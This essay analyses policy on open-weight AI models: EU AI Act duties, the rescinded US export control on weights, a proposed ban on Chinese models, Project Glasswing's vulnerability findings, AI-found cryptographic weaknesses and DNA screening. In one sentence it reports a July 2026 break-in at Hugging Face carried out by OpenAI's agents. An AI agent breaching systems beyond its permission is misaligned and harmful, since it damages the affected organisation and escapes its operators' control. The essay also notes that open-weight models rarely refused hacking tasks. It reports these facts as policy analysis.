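The EU's AI Act exempts providers that release general-purpose models under a free and open licence from some of its documentation requirements, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

Providers of models that were already on the EU market before August 2025 can write the missing documents and assess the risks by their August 2027 deadline, but they can't filter the training data of a model that people downloaded years ago.

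The Act also lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For a hosted model, this can work much like OpenAI's return to the earlier GPT-4o. For an open-weight model, the provider can take down its download page and European cloud companies can stop hosting the model, but a recall order can't reach copies whose owners can't be identified. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models seems to reflect this limit. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor and encourages their developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to users.

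People who modify a published model mostly escape these duties, because they count as providers only if they use a third of the original training compute, and few do. Fine-tuning one of the *Deep Ignorance* models on 300 million tokens would take about a six-hundredth of that threshold. Gomes calls this a blind spot, because the most dangerous changes to a model are among those that need the least compute.

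Lowering the threshold would not help much, since it would cover thousands of harmless hobbyists, and malicious users would not register. Laws on conduct would work better. Gomes points to the EU's revised product liability rules, under which a company that puts a modified model into a product can be liable for the harm it causes. Companies with money and a reputation to lose will take that seriously, though an anonymous user probably won't.

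### The American control on weights

The United States briefly planned to control the export of model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) set out a licence requirement for exporting the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The requirement also covered some models that developers abroad had trained on chips made with US technology. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could still send weights to most of the world without a licence.

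The licence requirement exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, even if its training had passed 10^26 operations. There is little point in guarding a file when anyone can download a better one. But each time somebody published a stronger open-weight model, all the closed models below it would drop out of the control. A developer could also free its own model from the requirement by publishing the weights, a step that nobody can reverse.

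The rule was never tested against theft or transfers of closed weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster confirms that this also removed the export category for model weights. The 2026 rule tightened access to chips in overseas data centers, so the government strengthened its control over the hardware used to make models while giving up its export control on finished models.

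### The debate on banning Chinese models

Moonshot published K3's weights on July 27, 2026, and allowed anyone, including in the United States, to use, copy, modify and distribute them. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes a heated argument in Silicon Valley over whether the United States should ban Chinese open-weight models, as more companies outside China adopted these models and Washington worried about China's progress.

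One argument for a ban is that it would at least keep Moonshot from winning American customers with K3, a model the White House had accused it of building with banned chips and by copying from an American model. Another argument is safety. Özcan and colleagues describe how one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, because developers share no standard for the decision. A government could use access to the American market as a bargaining tool. It could, for instance, allow US cloud companies to host only models whose developers had filtered the training data and let outsiders test the result.

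The main argument against a ban is that American hospitals and software companies would stop using K3, while foreign hackers would keep their copies. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help more organisations check and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A ban would take that help away from American defenders. Jensen Huang's warning that exclusion pushes China to build its own technology also counts against a ban.

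Gomes objects that people denied a model tend to get it through informal channels or unsupervised providers instead, so regulators see less. He cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their staff were using prohibited AI tools. He also worries about poorer countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those have the chips that AI needs, so for many others a downloadable model is the most realistic way to have AI that a foreign company can't switch off. This is a stronger argument against a worldwide restriction than against an American ban, which would leave those countries free to download K3.

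Gomes would rather build checks into chips that could prove what a chip was running or block very large unauthorised jobs. Such checks would apply to open-weight models wherever they ran, which no ban can do. But they would not affect the millions of chips already in use, and they would give whoever controlled them considerable power over what people compute.

The debate had not produced a general ban by November. Meyers was still asking what one would look like, and Moonshot had published K3.1 Pro in the meantime. A ban on hosting Chinese models would do little to protect against hackers, but it would probably reduce American companies' dependence on those models, which may be reason enough for some supporters.

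China's government is better placed to influence the next Chinese release. In October, it proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates or mutates malware, and restricting AI tools for finding software flaws. AsiaOne reports that the draft was still open for public comment. It is unclear whether the rules would cover a general-purpose model with strong hacking skills. If they did, Chinese developers might have to filter more thoroughly or offer some models only as hosted services.

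Any duty of this kind has to cover every developer near the frontier, because an attacker can choose whichever open model has the weakest safeguards. If Moonshot had cut K3.1 Pro's score to 40%, attackers could still have used DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. Regulators can still require more safeguards for Kimi K4, such as filtering from the start of pretraining and several months as a hosted model before anyone can download it. It has been too late to require these for K3.1 Pro since November 4.

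## Whether the time gained is used to prepare

If a government made Moonshot offer Kimi K4 only as a hosted model for several months, hospitals and software companies would have that long to prepare for downloadable copies, but they would still have to do the work. Defenders got a similar adaptation buffer against hacking in 2026, and they may still have one against code-breaking and biological weapons. The benefit has depended largely on whether anyone had the staff, the authority and a ready solution.

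### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but initially gave access to only about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing. These organisations could search their software for flaws before attackers had an equivalent model. Anthropic calls this a "head start" on its *Project Glasswing* page, which lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco and CrowdStrike among the partners.

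Large companies made good use of the time. The partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by May 22, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Mozilla has staff who know the code, and it can send the repaired browser straight to users.

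Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and change. Hospitals, banks and phone companies depend on such code (Linux Foundation, *Introducing Project Glasswing*), and its maintainers were already under strain before Glasswing began. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Counting flaws of every severity, 1,596 had been reported and 97 fixed (Openwall, 2026).

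Anthropic gave some reasonable excuses for the low numbers. Maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. But several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes.

The later figures are harder to excuse. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports them from Anthropic's public ledger.

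| Date in 2026 | What happened | Possible flaws found in open-source code | Recorded as fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | About 50 organisations get access | | |
| May 22 | First progress report | 23,019 | 97 |
| June 2 | Anthropic announces access for about 150 more | | |
| September 8 | An open-weight model is close to Mythos Preview by about this time | 26,153 | 202 |
| November 2 | Latest ledger update | 37,966 | 217 |

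According to figures in Poireault (2026), *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, software maintainers had fixed 4% of the roughly 5,080 reports they had received from Anthropic, excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, calls 217 fixes for 37,966 findings a "staggering failure". That comparison is too harsh, because Anthropic hadn't yet told maintainers about most of the findings.

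Even the 4% figure is probably too low. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number the ledger marks as fixed. The ledger also lists 1,670 duplicates, up from two in September. VulnCheck thinks other people are finding and fixing these flaws while Anthropic's reports are pending. If so, some of the duplicates have been fixed too, but they also suggest that attackers could find the same flaws independently.

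Human checking has been the main bottleneck. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (October 2026) reports that the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything, leaving them to do the sorting. By early November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of Anthropic's reports, rejecting 19 and rating the other six as minor.

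According to Gascón (2026) in *Newsletter #017*, most people who sort reports of security flaws in JavaScript software and fix the flaws are unpaid volunteers. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many of these projects, stopped all security work for almost three weeks from September 17 so that the volunteers could rest. It still disclosed 34 flaws that month, more than in any previous month.

Projects do better when a bug report comes with a fix. Trail of Bits, a security company that sends both to 70 open-source codebases, lists 2,036 reported bugs. Maintainers have accepted fixes for 466 of them, or 23%. Businesses repairing their own code were faster still. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security tool patched over 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7. That model was already on public sale, so these repairs didn't depend on anyone restricting Mythos Preview.

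The delay therefore helped organisations that already had security staff, and everyone who uses their products, much more than it helped volunteer projects. The ledger gained only 15 fixes in the eight weeks before November 2. At that rate, the extra two to six months that much tighter chip controls might provide would add roughly 15 to 50 more. Paying maintainers, or writing fixes for them, would probably achieve more than another few months of restricted access.

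### Defenders who were left out

Anthropic published *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) almost two months after the first partners got access. Even the enlarged group of about 200 was tiny compared with the number of organisations that attackers might target. A hospital outside the group could benefit indirectly, but only after its suppliers had fixed their products and the hospital had installed the updates.

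In late August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that hospitals, water plants and others had a "limited window" of months to strengthen their defences, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). GLM-5.3, the open-weight model with similar abilities, came out at about the same time. Organisations that began preparing only after this warning had already missed most of the head start.

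Open-weight models can help those outside the restricted group. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, in responding to the July 2026 breach by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent the break-in, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

A company investigating a breach has good reasons to run a model on its own servers. It may not want to send passwords or customer records to an outside developer, and a hosted model may refuse to analyse attack code. AISI lists private use among the benefits of open-weight models. It also found that on hacking tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6.

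GLM-5.2 had come out only in June. If a rule had required Z.ai to offer it only as a hosted model for the first three months, Hugging Face couldn't have downloaded it in July. Hugging Face might have managed with an older model, so this one case doesn't show that such a rule would do more harm than good. But anyone calculating the benefit of a longer open-weight lag should subtract what defenders lose while they wait for the weights.

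The low price and privacy of open-weight models also help attackers, and AISI's testers met few refusals when they used these models for hacking tasks. Hosted services can partly make up for what defenders would lose under a delay. Anthropic, for example, relaxes some of its safeguards for security professionals whose work it has verified. That helps established security companies more than a small organisation that has just discovered a break-in.

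### Weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet

When a browser connects to a bank, public-key cryptography lets the two computers agree on a secret key and lets the browser check that it has reached the real bank. Both depend on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A large quantum computer could solve the problems behind today's main methods, RSA and elliptic curves. Governments and companies have therefore spent years preparing to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different problems.

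AI now threatens some of the old methods before such a computer exists. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes how researchers used Mythos Preview to attack two algorithms. They significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, and found a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use.

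In a joint statement published on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They see no immediate threat to the public, but have moved their own switch to post-quantum standards from "several years out" to the first half of 2027.

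Most other organisations plan to take much longer. The American dates below come from Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, and The Hacker News (2026), and the British dates from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

| Who is switching | Date |
|---|---|
| Buyers of new US national security systems | From January 1, 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027, critical systems earlier |
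| Google | 2029 |
| US federal agencies, most important systems | End of 2030 for agreeing on keys; end of 2031 for signatures |
| UK organisations | 2031 for priority upgrades; 2035 for everything |

On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The same day, eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the government's call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), but they set no common deadline. According to a report quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), British officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery had been made but left their timetable unchanged.

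Experience suggests some organisations will miss even the later dates. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, recalls that US agencies had until December 2009 to adopt DNSSEC, a system for verifying the records that direct users to a website. Nearly seventeen years later, some federal domains still lack it. Replacing cryptography can also mean replacing equipment, because some devices can't change the method they use to check their own software.

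### When others will find the same weaknesses

These organisations can't use the open-weight lag of three to ten months to work out how long they have. The models that found these weaknesses are not public, so the lag has not started if it is counted from public release.

Suppose a company's internal model finds a weakness in September, the company releases the model in March, and an open-weight model matches it in August. The open-weight model comes five months after the release, but defenders who learned of the weakness in September would have eleven months to prepare. If a rival company's internal model finds the same weakness in November, the rival learns of it two months after the first company and four months before the public can use the first model.

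Two American companies made such discoveries separately, which suggests that a third could. The companies point out that other countries also have research labs. Another lab doesn't need a model as good as theirs in every respect, and mathematicians might find a weakness without using a model. If a government's code-breakers found one, they would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the algorithms the NSA wants operators to search for that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst is less sure, because earlier NSA guidance already favoured other methods. If Valsorda is right, these public clues give a rival a good idea of where to look. Repeating the discovery could still take a long time if it required unusual expertise or a great deal of computing, so any estimate of the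 lag could be too short or too long.

Secrecy also makes it harder for defenders to decide what to replace first. Valsorda thinks RSA may be acceptable as a temporary substitute. But Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed on the discovery, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*).

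Delay protects some information better than other information. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. A bank that changes how it agrees on keys protects its new messages right away, but not those somebody has already recorded. Changing signatures brings most of its benefit at the end, because a browser that accepts both old and new certificates remains open to forged old ones until it stops trusting them.

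Earlier preparation has given defenders one large advantage. The replacement standards already exist, and the new weaknesses don't affect them. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026) in July, thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the switch was already under way. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience, since preparing for quantum computers turned out to help against AI as well.

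The replacements may need replacing too. Just before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published a separate result that slightly weakened confidence in the mathematics behind two of the new standards, though it offers no practical attack. Organisations that make their systems easier to update during this switch will be better prepared if someone finds a practical attack.

The months of secrecy look valuable for Anthropic, OpenAI and anyone else who can switch quickly, but they are probably too few for a government department that expects to finish switching in 2031. Tighter chip controls might slow a foreign lab's search, but they would have to slow it for four or five years to cover that department's whole schedule.

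### DNA screening and other biological defences

Governments have had well over a year to act on OpenAI's 2025 warning that AI could help novices create biological threats. Nobody knows when open-weight models will offer such help. AISI cautions that its estimates of how far these models lag in hacking can't be applied to other abilities.

Screening DNA orders is one of the cheaper defences. Somebody trying to build a virus from its published genetic sequence would usually need to buy synthetic DNA. The supplier can compare the order with known dangerous sequences and check the customer's identity. The US government first published guidance on this in 2010, but screening has remained inconsistent. In a test made public in 2024, MIT researchers with the FBI's approval ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them.

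The United States then came close to a stronger system, a 2024 framework that would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states. At the start of 2026, no law in force in the United States, Britain or the EU required every supplier to screen.

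Researchers at Microsoft made better use of a delay. In 2023, they found that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software often failed to recognise the DNA that encodes them. They privately told the software's makers and government officials, and helped develop an update before publishing the problem in October 2025. The updated programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The work was done on computers, so nobody knows how many of the proteins would have been toxic. The update can also only catch orders placed with DNA suppliers that use it.

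Other defences take longer. The first Covid-19 vaccines were authorised about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, which was exceptionally fast. A few months' warning is therefore not enough to develop and distribute a new vaccine, though it could be enough to buy protective equipment or update screening software. In August 2025, the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The EU, by contrast, adopted a plan for stockpiling medical supplies in July 2025, and Britain's 2023 biological security strategy sets goals for 2030.

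Governments have wasted much of the time they had to require screening, since they already knew what to ask of suppliers. The months gained may be too few to prepare vaccines, even if they are used well. Delaying the release of dangerous models would still be worthwhile because one successful attack could kill so many people. But legislators can make screening compulsory without waiting for a better estimate of that delay.
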